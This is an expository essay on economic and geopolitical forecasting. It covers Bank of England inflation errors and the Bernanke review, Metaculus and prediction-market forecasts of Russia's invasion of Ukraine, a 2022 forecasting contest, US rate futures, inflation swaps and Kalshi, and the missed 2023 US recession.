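In the third quarter of 2022, gas cost more than four times what the Bank had assumed. But staff calculated the 4 points with a model they had since improved, partly to handle energy better. As in the example above, a better model can turn some model error into assumption error. The table may therefore overstate how much perfect knowledge of energy prices would have helped the Bank with the models it had in 2021.

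Another wrong assumption, about interest rates, made the forecast error smaller. In August 2021 markets expected the Bank to raise its rate by 0.45 points, but the eventual increase was 5.15 points. Higher rates reduce inflation, so a forecaster who had known about the increase would have forecast lower inflation and missed by more.

A year later the Bank instead overestimated inflation. In August 2022 it forecast 13.1% for the fourth quarter, which was 2.3 points too high at a horizon of one quarter. Its convention of including only announced policies probably contributed, because the government did not announce its cap on household energy bills until September. The Bank had also assumed that energy prices would stay very high. In November it went back to assuming that they would follow futures prices, and wholesale prices then fell even faster than futures had implied.

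Energy prices explain much less of why inflation stayed high. The Bank's two-year-ahead inflation forecasts made since mid-2021 have been too low by nearly 2 percentage points on average, although energy prices often fell by more than it had assumed. Bank staff think the main reason is second-round effects, in which people who expect high inflation ask for higher wages, and firms then raise prices to cover those wages. Using a British version of Bernanke and Blanchard's model, they estimate that these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

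The Bank's main model at the time, COMPASS, fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2%, and its forecasts tended to return inflation to target too quickly. The old model in the four-period example made a similar error when it kept returning to a mean that had moved. Policymakers knew about the problem and added their own estimates of second-round effects, which reduced but did not eliminate the errors.

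### Were the Bank's forecasts still worth having?

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with two simple benchmarks. One assumes no change in inflation, and the other is an equation that uses only past inflation, re-estimated on the latest 60 observations. These are the mean absolute errors for 2019 to 2023, in percentage points.

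| Horizon | Bank of England | "No change" | Equation on past inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| One year | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| Two years | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| Three years | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's forecasts were clearly better up to a year ahead and no better than the equation's after that. Coroneo then tested whether the differences could be due to chance. For 2019 to 2023, the Bank significantly beat "no change" at every horizon and the equation up to a year ahead when the test used the absolute size of the errors. Other weightings, such as squaring the errors, gave significant results less often, which is unsurprising with only 20 quarters of data and a few very large misses in 2022.

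Coroneo also compared the Bank's forecasts with those of the roughly 30 professional forecasters the Treasury surveys. The two sets were almost the same and differed significantly in only one test, which favoured the Bank. She points out that both may have relied on the same market path for interest rates, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

The Bank's own evaluation covers 2015 to 2025 and gives similar results. One year ahead, an equation based on past inflation had errors 20% larger than the Bank's, and outside forecasters had errors about 10% larger. Two and three years ahead, the errors were all similar. The Bank's typical error one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 3.7 in 2022–2025. All the forecasts became much less useful for setting interest rates, though the Bank's kept a small lead.

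### The Bernanke review

In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke and his team held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the committee's meetings before publishing the review in April 2024.

Ben Bernanke thought the most serious problem at the Bank of England was the state of its forecasting software and models. Some software was out of date, staff did tasks by hand that should have been automated, and producing the next forecast left them little time to repair the models. COMPASS, the Bank's main forecasting model, had lost much of its influence, and staff relied on a collection of smaller models and a great deal of judgement.

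Each new forecast also began from the previous one, with small changes for new data. Bernanke warned that this habit, and the use of judgement to cover up problems in the models, could make the Bank slower to recognise a change in the economy. This may be the review's most important finding for forecasters worried about structural breaks.

Several of his twelve recommendations follow from it. In his view, staff should routinely analyse large forecast errors, especially those that wrong assumptions cannot explain, and discuss with policymakers whether the models need changing. He also says the Bank should replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS. The new models should not assume that people always expect 2% inflation in the long run, and they should let wages and prices push each other up.

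Bernanke also recommended that the Bank give less prominence to its central forecast and publish selected scenarios beside it, such as one in which energy prices stay high. He wanted it to drop its fan charts, which show a widening range of possible outcomes around the forecast. The Bank based the width of the fan mainly on its forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. Policymakers could then tilt the fan towards higher or lower outcomes. Bernanke thought the charts had weak foundations and conveyed little to the public.

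He left open whether the policymakers should publish their own forecast of interest rates, as some other central banks do.

### Critics of the review

Coroneo agrees that the Bank should keep better records of its judgements and learn from its errors, but objects to replacing fan charts with scenarios. A scenario describes what follows from one risk, while a fan chart gives the probabilities of a range of outcomes. Whoever chooses the scenarios may leave out the risk that turns out to matter, as happened with the COVID-19 scenarios when new variants arrived. Coroneo would keep both and base the probabilities on better statistical methods.

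Coroneo would also go further than Bernanke on interest rates. Markets have been a poor guide to the Bank's decisions. Investors expected rate increases in 2010 and 2011 that never came, and after 2021 they repeatedly expected lower rates than the Bank set. She suggests leaving the forecast to staff, who could use the interest rate path from their model without committing the policymakers to it.

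Aikman and Barwell (2026), summarising the reactions of people who follow the Bank closely, report extensive discussion of what the review had left out, including whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates and whether staff should own the forecast.

Alan Taylor, one of the policymakers, defends both the central forecast and the fan chart in *Central reservations* (2026). He argues that a scenario is always a departure from some baseline, so a mistake in the baseline carries over into every scenario. He adds that removing the fan chart doesn't remove the uncertainty and may make the forecast look more precise than it is. I find this persuasive as a case for keeping probabilities, but the old charts showed them poorly because their width was based mainly on past errors.

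### What the Bank has changed

By early 2026 the Bank had adopted a new version of COMPASS that treats energy in more detail, and had changed its policy models so that interest rates affect the economy faster. The central forecast used to be the committee's best collective judgement, but now a majority of members has to regard it as a reasonable baseline. In January 2026 the Bank responded to Bernanke's call to learn from errors by publishing an evaluation of its forecasts, with data and code that anyone can download. The evaluation found that the forecasts were weakest on wages and the labour market, and the Bank is still working on these.

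Another energy shock soon tested the new approach. In February 2026 the Bank forecast that inflation would be 2.0% in April. War in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and inflation in April was 2.8%. Taylor attributes almost all of the error to energy.

The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The Bank had last omitted a central forecast in May 2020. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 in the mildest scenario, which assumes that energy prices follow futures prices and that there are no second-round effects. The most severe scenario uses energy prices that had only about a 5% chance of being exceeded, based on options prices.

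This went further than Bernanke had recommended, since he wanted scenarios published alongside a central forecast. Taylor also points out that the three scenarios vary both the size of the energy shock and the strength of second-round effects, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes. He plotted all nine combinations and found that the energy shock explains most of the differences between them in the first year, while second-round effects become important only in the second and third years. Early data will therefore be of little help in judging which scenario is right.

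Scenarios without probabilities are also harder to evaluate. A central forecast has a single error that can be measured, but almost any outcome will be near one of three scenarios. Taylor suggests adding some guidance on how likely each scenario is, which would make them easier to check.

The ECB kept publishing a central forecast in the same crisis. In March 2026 it forecast average inflation of 2.6% for the year (ECB, 2026). Its *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2026), published in June, add alternative scenarios for energy. The ECB has also published fan charts since March 2023, although Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop them a year later.

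British inflation had reached 3.5% by September 2026. In the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), policymakers expected it to rise to around 5% by mid-2027, well above the peak in the mildest of the Bank's April scenarios. They raised the interest rate to 4%, although they had seen little evidence so far of second-round effects.

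## Forecasting platforms and Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Central banks can take energy prices from futures markets without estimating the chance of a war, but forecasting platforms asked about it directly. In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the Ukrainian border, several opened questions on whether Russia would invade. The full-scale invasion began on 24 February 2022.

### The Metaculus forecast

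Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) opened on 11 December and drew 1,157 forecasters. Its community prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with the best track records.

Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists five community predictions from before the invasion: 35%, 52%, 65%, 75% and 89%. The table adds medians that Hanania (2022), a commentator, noted at the time and compared with his own forecasts, and a figure for 31 January from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2022). The Brier scores measure how accurate each forecast was, given that Russia invaded (lower is better).

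| Date | Community prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| 31 January | 44% | 0.31 |
| 2 February | 49% | 0.26 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 16 February | 60% | 0.16 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

The forecast fell in late January, when the United States and Russia were holding talks, and again after 12 February, although Metaculus described the increase as steady. Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, and answering 50% throughout scores 0. The community scored −6.1 because the high forecasts of the last few days came too late to make up for the earlier weeks.

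Around 18 February 2022, according to Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus, the community median for the probability of an invasion was 79%, while the Metaculus Prediction, which weights users by track record, was 65%. Users with the best records were therefore more sceptical than the rest, and the weighting worsened the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.12.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster with an excellent record, told 80,000 Hours (2022) that in January he had thought Russia probably wouldn't invade because an invasion made no sense for it. He called this mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see a situation the way you do. He added that forecasts can be slow to change because most forecasters have other jobs.

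Clay Graubard, who appeared in the same interview, had more time for the question and towards the end spent eight or nine hours a day on it. He put the chance of an invasion at 62% around 1 January, lowered it during the talks, and had raised it to 88% by the start of February and about 99% by 21 February. He credits his accuracy to a theory of what each side wanted, which he used to judge which news mattered. De Neufville doubts that anyone should go as high as 99%, because there are always possibilities nobody has thought of.

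### Prediction markets before the invasion

In theory, prediction markets correct themselves, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it. The invasion was a poor test of this because the larger exchanges, PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi, did not offer a market on it, so only small and new sites did.

People bet real money on Insight Prediction. In mid-February its price implied a 22% chance of invasion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, while most platforms were between 48% and 60%. A contract paying $1 if Russia invaded would have cost 22 cents, so someone who believed the chance was 60% could expect to gain 38 cents on each contract, a return of 173%. On the eve of the invasion the price still implied only a 78% chance.

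Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the prediction market's founder, the economist Douglas Campbell, who said that nearly all the bets against an invasion came from one large trader. With only a handful of others in the market, that trader could hold the price down. Campbell had also offered to trade on both sides so that others could bet, which left him with too many "No" shares. He kept them until the outcome was obvious. He also thought the winners had bet too little, since someone who made $20,000 could quickly have made $200,000.

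Traders may have passed up a large expected profit because they weren't sure the site would pay. *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022), whose author won $20,000 there with a group of fellow forecasters, warned readers that the site could still be a scam. Alexander saw the price of 22% and was too suspicious to invest.

Manifold, which uses play money, did worse. Its price was 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Alexander spent some play money to push the price up, but it went straight back down.

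### Good Judgment and the problem of wording

Good Judgment is a company that grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. It employs "superforecasters", people who have repeatedly scored near the top of large forecasting tournaments. In Astral Codex Ten's comparison, Metaculus did slightly better than the superforecasters, whose probabilities reacted most to news. Alexander could not tell how much of the difference was due to question wording.

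The wording of the questions varied a lot. Metaculus asked about any invasion before 2023. On INFER, a platform funded largely by the US government, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 Russian troops, and its final crowd forecast was 89%. On Good Judgment's public site, the user Nick-Nolan (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russia of invading by 31 May. An earlier deadline or a higher troop threshold can only lower the probability, so forecasters on a platform with a lower forecast were not necessarily less perceptive.

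All these platforms were also forecasting the same event, so comparing them is only a single test. Graubard called the result "not the forecasting community's finest hour", but the *Forecasting Newsletter* was not sure that was fair. Some people did find the forecasts useful. The newsletter quotes a Metaculus user who moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February entirely because of them. The forecast was then around 60–65%, more than high enough to justify leaving.

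### Forecasts of how the war would go

After the invasion began, forecasters expected Kyiv to fall. The table tracks two Metaculus questions across four posts on Alexander's blog: the 28 February post, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The six cities in the second question are Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kherson.

| Question | 28 February | 14 March | 21 March | 18 April |
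|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Kyiv fall by 1 April? | 69% | 14% | 2% | – |
| Will three of six big cities fall by 1 June? | 71% | 70% | 53% | 5% |

Kyiv did not fall, and Russia captured only two of the six cities, Mariupol and Kherson. The 69% forecast has a Brier score of 0.48, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The forecast had been as high as 90% on the first day of the war, and a 90% forecast scores 0.81.

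Forecasts made before the invasion were better on this point. In mid-February, forecasters estimated that if Russia invaded at all, it had about a 30% chance of taking Kyiv, 66% of taking Kharkiv and 80% of taking Mariupol. These forecasts had to allow for an invasion limited to the east. When Russia attacked the capital, forecasters raised their estimates sharply because they assumed it would succeed at whatever it tried.

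Military experts made the same mistake. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their judgements of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality".

People who correctly predicted the invasion were often wrong about how the war would go. Hanania put the chance of an invasion at 65% on 2 February, when the Metaculus median was 49%, but expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, as the Afghan government had in 2021. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, thought that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine and that Putin would therefore not try. Both men reasonably linked the chance of an invasion to the chance of an easy victory, since a country is more likely to invade if it can win easily. But the decision depended on how strong Putin believed Russia was, and Hanania suspects that Putin also wrongly expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

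### Did forecasters update too slowly?

The Kyiv forecast fell almost every day for two weeks. Alexander asked whether this showed that forecasters were reacting too slowly, since traders should not be able to predict which way a price will move next. The Metaculus median can lag because old forecasts stay in it until enough new ones replace them. Market prices don't have that problem, but the price of a Polymarket contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would still be president in April moved in a similar way.

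As Alexander's readers pointed out, some of the decline was bound to happen because the deadline was getting closer. If the danger is constant, a 69% chance over 32 days is about 3.6% a day. At that rate, the forecast would have fallen to 48% by 14 March, with 18 days left, and to 33% a week later. The actual forecasts were 14% and 2%, so the approaching deadline explains less than half of the fall by 14 March. The rest reflects news from the battlefield, which may well have pointed the same way day after day, so a steady fall is only weak evidence of slow updating.

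Better evidence comes from *Ukraine Post #1*, a blog post Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in the first week of the war. He argued that if people had expected Kyiv to fall within days, the forecast should already have dropped much further because the city had held out. He also admitted that he had little reason to change his own forecasts after entering them.

Mowshowitz noticed that the two forecasts in the table were hard to reconcile. If Kyiv fell, at least two of the other cities would almost certainly fall too, and Russia had two more months to take them. The chance of three cities falling should therefore have been well above the chance of Kyiv falling, but on 28 February the two forecasts were almost equal. Metaculus users answered each question separately, and the site did not require their answers to be consistent.

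### The 2022 contest

In early 2022, 508 people entered a contest run by Alexander with Sam Marks and Eric Neyman. They gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, including whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reports the results.

The organisers used a logarithmic score. Each answer scores minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower totals are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.69, 90% scores 0.11 and 1% scores 4.6. This penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Answering 50% to every question would have given a total of 40.21, and 11% of entrants did worse.

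The comparison with prediction markets covers the 61 questions for which the organisers had market prices.

| Forecast | Percentile among the 508 entrants |
|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th |
| Average of the 12 superforecasters | 97th |
| Prediction market prices | 99.5th |

The markets beat 506 of the 508 people. But entrants could spend at most five minutes researching each question, while traders could take as long as they liked, so the result may only show that more research helps. Still, the markets did this well even though most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders. Marks and Neyman suggest that these small markets did well because people bet only on questions they knew something about, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything.

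Luck could also explain part of the result. In March 2022 Alexander wrote that most of these markets had only one or two bets and were "wildly off everyone else's guesses", and he did not expect a fair test. Prices far from the consensus can score very well or very badly in any one year.

### Answering linked questions together

The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, thought other entrants were underrating the chance of an invasion. He also thought an invasion would push inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrencies, far from what most people expected. So he answered the questions about them with an invasion in mind and gave higher probabilities than he would have if he had considered each question alone.

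Suppose Russia has a 0.5 probability of invading, and high inflation has a probability of 0.8 if it invades and 0.3 if it doesn't. The probability is then 0.4 that Russia invades and inflation is high, 0.1 that it invades and inflation isn't high, 0.15 that it doesn't invade and inflation is high, and 0.35 that neither happens.

| | High inflation | No high inflation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
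| No invasion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Suppose the chance of an invasion is 50%, and the chance of high inflation is 55% overall but 80% if there is an invasion. The probability of both is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A forecaster who treated them as independent would calculate 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, which is almost a third too low. A forecaster who had estimated how the invasion would affect inflation could also have raised the inflation forecast from 55% to 80% on the day of the invasion.

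But the contest had no questions about combinations, and the most accurate answer to the inflation question on its own is 55%. Kupyn's approach is closer to answering 80%. The table shows the expected Brier score of each answer.

| Answer on high inflation | If Russia invades | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Answering 80% gives a worse score on average but a better one if Russia invades, and the advantage grows with every question linked to the invasion. This is a good strategy for winning a contest with 508 entrants, where finishing last is no worse than finishing second. Kupyn said openly that he was maximising his chance of winning, not the accuracy of each answer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, had also told the organisers that he was being deliberately overconfident. High ranks in a contest like this therefore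 partly reflect which gambles succeeded.

A finance worker using the name Skerry took the opposite strategy, leaning towards "no change", and came third under one of the two ways the organisers resolved disputed questions. Skerry thought that at most three of the questions depended on the year's dramatic events.

The contest covered one year with one main event, so its 71 questions were not independent tests. If the scores on every pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.1, the average score across all 71 would be about as informative as an average across nine independent questions. Kupyn thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

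## Market prices for US interest rates and inflation

Traders in US interest rate markets had a lot of money at stake, while most people who forecast the war in Ukraine had little or none. In December 2021, these traders were betting on how far the Federal Reserve would raise its rate in 2022. The target range rose from 0–0.25% that month to 4.25–4.50% a year later.

### Interest rate expectations in December 2021

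The Fed sets a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Federal funds futures settle at 100 minus the average rate over a month, so a price of 99 implies an expected rate of 1%. CME, the exchange that lists the futures, uses their prices to calculate the probabilities of rate changes. On 15 December 2021, it put the probability of at least three quarter-point rises in 2022 at 62% and of four or more at 32.2%, according to DailyFX's *Federal Reserve* (2021). The median outcome was therefore three rises.

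Fed officials published their own projections that afternoon in the *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021). Ten of the 18 also projected three rises, and two projected four, the most of any official. The table uses the midpoint of the target range, so the outcome is 4.375%.

| Forecast for the end of 2022 | Rate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 0.125% | +4.25 |
| Fed officials, median, September 2021 | 0.3% | +4.1 |
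| Fed officials, median, December 2021 | 0.875% | +3.5 |
| Fed officials, highest, December 2021 | 1.125% | +3.25 |
| Futures, median outcome, December 2021 | 0.875% | +3.5 |

The actual increase was equal to 17 quarter-point rises. The error in the futures forecast was only 18% smaller than the error from assuming that the Fed would leave rates unchanged.

Forecasts for later years were no better. Vecchio (2021) reported that futures on three-month interest rates implied a rise of 1.43 percentage points by the end of 2023, but the Fed raised its rate by 5.25 points. In November, investors still expected rates to peak below 2%, although Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed Has More to Do Than the Market Recognizes* (2021) argued that they were probably wrong.

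By December 2021, traders and economists expected interest rates to rise sooner than they had before, but their expectations for rates in later years did not appear to have risen. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for that month describe surveys in which the median respondent moved the expected first rise from early 2023 to June 2022. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in March 2022.

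The Conference Board's *Fed Signals Three 25bp Rate Hikes in 2022* notes that Fed officials' new projections matched what markets had priced in before the meeting. But traders listen to officials and officials watch market prices, so their agreement is weak evidence that either group was right. The same is true of the agreement between the Bank of England and outside forecasters.

Much of the error came from inflation. The median official expected 2.6% inflation in 2022 on the PCE index, and the highest projection was 3.2%, but the actual figure was over 5%. All 18 officials said that uncertainty about inflation was higher than usual, and 15 thought it more likely to come in above their forecast than below. Even so, the 70% interval published with the median ran only from 1.7% to 3.5%, because its width was based on average forecast errors over the previous 20 years.

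Forecasters also underestimated how strongly the Fed would react to inflation. In *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy*, Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam (2024) used surveys to estimate how much forecasters expected the Fed to raise rates for each extra point of inflation. Their estimate rose significantly after the Fed's first rate increase in March 2022. A forecaster who had predicted the inflation of 2022 but kept the old view of the Fed would still have forecast interest rates that were too low. Errors about inflation and about the Fed's response interacted, as in the gas price example.

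### Inflation swaps

In an inflation swap, one party pays a fixed rate and receives the actual inflation rate. Bloomberg (2023) gives the example of a buyer who pays $1,027 on a $1,000 contract and receives $1,040 if prices rise by 4%. The fixed rate, here 2.7%, can be read as a market forecast of inflation.

In *The Swaps Strike Back*, Diercks, Campbell and colleagues (2023) compared one-year swaps with the Blue Chip survey from September 2004 to October 2022. Neither predicted the surge in inflation, though the swaps came somewhat closer. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results.

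| Months included | Swaps | Survey | Share of months in which swaps were closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 218 months | 2.01 | 1.98 | 56% |
| Without months when swaps implied falling prices | 1.92 | 2.00 | 57.5% |
| Months with inflation above its median of about 2% | 2.16 | 2.39 | 68% |

There were 12 months, mostly during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the start of the pandemic, when swaps implied that prices would fall. Excluding the crisis months is reasonable because the collapse of Lehman Brothers forced sales of inflation-linked bonds and distorted market prices. But a trader in April 2020 could not be sure whether a low price came from a lack of buyers or a real risk of deflation.

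The evidence for swaps is also weaker than a sample of 218 months would suggest, because each forecast covers 11 months of unknown inflation, which leaves only about 20 separate periods. Neither method was significantly better on average, with or without the 12 months.

Averaging the swap and survey forecasts barely helped, because traders with money at stake mostly made the same errors as the economists surveyed. An equal mix had a root mean squared error of 1.95, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the two sets of errors.

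Swaps did better when inflation fell. According to Bloomberg's column, traders correctly anticipated in spring 2022, when inflation was 8.6%, that it would be 4% in May 2023. But this example covers only one month, chosen after the result was known, and 4% was near the top of the 3.1–4.1% range in which the swaps had traded. Like the professional forecasters, who were also accurate as inflation fell, traders may simply have expected it to return towards its old level.

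### Turning contract prices into probabilities

A future or a swap gives one number, the average of what traders expect. Getting probabilities from federal funds futures requires an extra assumption, usually that a meeting has only two possible outcomes. Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market that opened in July 2021, lists several contracts on each event, each paying $1 if the outcome is above a stated level. Together, their prices give a full probability distribution.

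*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) shows how to derive probabilities from contract prices, using the Fed's December 2025 meeting as an example. In July 2025, a contract that would pay if the upper end of the Fed's target range was above 4.0% after the meeting cost $0.40, and one for above 4.25% cost $0.22. Only the first contract pays if the upper end is exactly 4.25%, and both pay if it is higher, so the $0.18 difference in price implies an 18% chance of a 4.00–4.25% range.

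The next table adds two invented prices, $0.88 for "above 3.5" and $0.68 for "above 3.75", to complete the distribution.

| Upper end of the target range | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50% or lower | 1 − 0.88 | 12% |
| 3.75% | 0.88 − 0.68 | 20% |
| 4.00% | 0.68 − 0.40 | 28% |
| 4.25% | 0.40 − 0.22 | 18% |
| 4.50% or higher | 0.22 | 22% |

The most likely outcome and the median are both 4.00%. The mean is about 4.05%, if the two open-ended groups count as 3.50% and 4.50%.

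In practice, few people trade the contracts on extreme outcomes, so their last price may be days old, and a contract on "above 4.5" can cost more than one on "above 4.25", which would imply a negative probability for the range between them. Researchers smooth such cases out. *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations* (Swanson, Wang and Wu, 2025) usually leaves the highest and lowest contracts out of its main estimates because they make the average erratic. This is sensible in normal times, but it discards the outcomes that matter most when a variable is about to move far outside its usual range.

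Prices may also include a risk premium. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 20% chance of high unemployment. A dollar is worth more to people in a slump, so they may pay $0.25 for a contract that pays $1 if unemployment is high. Reading that price as a probability gives 25%. Diercks, Katz and Wright found some sign of this on Kalshi, where low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than prices implied. They found no significant mismatch for core inflation or the Fed's rate.

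Risk premiums are too small to explain the errors of more than 3 percentage points in 2021 forecasts for 2022. Estimates cited in the swaps study put the average premium in one-year inflation expectations below 0.1 percentage points, and other studies it reviews find little or none in short-term interest rate swaps.

Another distortion is the favourite–longshot bias, in which traders pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* reports that researchers at the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, found this bias on Kalshi in economic, political and entertainment contracts, and in both busy and quiet markets. If contracts costing $0.05 pay out only three times in 100, for example, their buyers lose 40% on average, and the prices exaggerate the chance of a surprise.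 Kalshi's minimum price of $0.01 also means that prices cannot show a chance below 1%. In 2021, traders made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to a large rise in rates.

### How accurate Kalshi has been

Diercks, Katz and Wright compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with standard forecasts. About 150 days before a Fed meeting, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations, which asks financial firms for their forecasts. At about 60 days, Kalshi was slightly more accurate than federal funds futures.

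On the day before each meeting, the most likely outcome according to Kalshi's prices was always the one the Fed chose. Futures had an average error of 0.01 percentage points, and the difference is statistically significant. But that result depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut and Kalshi's prices correctly implied that the larger cut was more likely. The comparison is also between Kalshi's most likely outcome and the average outcome implied by futures. If there is a 96% chance of no change and a 4% chance of a quarter-point cut, the average is off by 0.01 points even if the Fed makes no change. The mean of Kalshi's distribution also had an average error of 0.01 points.

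The benchmark for economic data was the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises economists' forecasts shortly before each release. The table shows mean absolute errors on the day of the release, in percentage points.

| Release | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

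Only the advantage on headline inflation is statistically significant, and for the median only at the 10% level. That advantage is less than 0.02 points, whereas economists' forecasts of 2021 inflation missed by about 3 points or more. Most of what determines next week's inflation figure has already happened, so forecasting it is very different from forecasting a turning point a year ahead.

### The rate rise of June 2022

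Kalshi had a contract on whether the upper end of the Fed's target range would be above 2.25% after the July 2022 meeting. In May, when the upper end was 1%, the price implied a chance of about 10%. On 15 June the Fed raised the range by 0.75 percentage points, its first rise of that size since 1994, and the implied chance jumped to about 80%. It drifted up further before the Fed raised rates by another 0.75 points in July and the contract paid out.

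Federal funds futures also moved within minutes. The August rate they implied rose from about 1.8% in May to about 2.3%. Kalshi's implied forecast for third-quarter GDP growth fell significantly, as standard economic models predict when interest rates rise unexpectedly.

Swanson and colleagues use the episode to show that Kalshi's prices respond quickly to news and track futures closely. The prices were less impressive as forecasts. The 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, against 0.04 for the 80% forecast, and the forecast improved only after the Fed had made half of the required increase.

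### What the Kalshi record leaves open

Kalshi opened after inflation had begun to rise in 2021, so its prices cannot show whether a prediction market would have forecast the surge. Its contracts on core inflation started in June 2022, on annual inflation in November 2022, and on monthly job growth in March 2023. Its rate contracts cover roughly the next four Fed meetings, or about six months, which is too short to test a forecast like the one futures traders got wrong in December 2021.

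Early trading was also thin. Between July 2021 and January 2025, the typical rate contract had two trades worth $164 in total on days when it traded. Trading on the typical unemployment release totaled about $9,600 across all its contracts. Volume has since grown to nearly 100 million contracts for the Fed's September 2025 meeting, so the early record may understate how accurate the market is now.

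The averages cover both 2022 and much calmer years. The Fed left its rate unchanged at all eight meetings from September 2023 to July 2024, so a forecast of "no change" was right each time. Good average accuracy over such a period is weak evidence of accuracy when rates are rising at every meeting.

Kalshi also prices each variable separately. Diercks, Katz and Wright point out that you couldn't work out the chance of high inflation and low growth together from its contracts on inflation and growth in 2025. If each has a probability of 20%, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how closely they are linked.

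## The US recession forecast for 2023

After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates rapidly in 2022, most economists expected a recession in 2023. Instead, output grew faster than in 2022 and unemployment stayed below 4%.

### What forecasters expected

In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), 38 forecasters gave a 47.2% chance that GDP would fall in the first quarter of 2023, and a chance between 43.5% and 49.4% for each of the other three quarters. Their median forecast for GDP growth in 2023 was 0.7%.

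Each of these four figures is the chance of a fall in a single quarter, not the chance of a recession. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates American recessions looks for a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The figures also don't give the chance of at least one falling quarter in 2023, which would be 92% if the quarters were independent and about 49% if they all rose or fell together.

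In mid-December, Bloomberg asked 38 economists directly about a recession. The probability was 70% and the median growth forecast 0.3%, according to Fox Business' *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?* (2022). *Economists were mostly dead wrong about America crashing into recession* (Daniel, 2023) describes the same 70% as the share of economists who expected a recession. That is a different quantity, because if every economist saw a 55% chance of recession, the share expecting one would be 100%. A poll by the National Association for Business Economics did measure a share, and 58% of its respondents thought a recession more likely than not.

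The most extreme forecast came from Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm. In October 2022 it put the probability of a recession within 12 months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023).

Some forecasters were less pessimistic. Goldman Sachs put the chance of a recession at 35%, and Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, did not think one was inevitable. In the Belfer Center's *The Global Economy as of End-2022*, Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, put the chance at about 50% for 2023 and 75% within two years, compared with a usual 15% a year. He thought it foolish to claim that anyone could predict a recession with certainty.

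### How large the errors were

Output was 2.9% higher in 2023 than in 2022, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series on the St. Louis Fed's data site. This is the right figure to compare with the growth forecasts above, which are for the year as a whole. Output grew 3.4% from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2023, according to a second FRED series.

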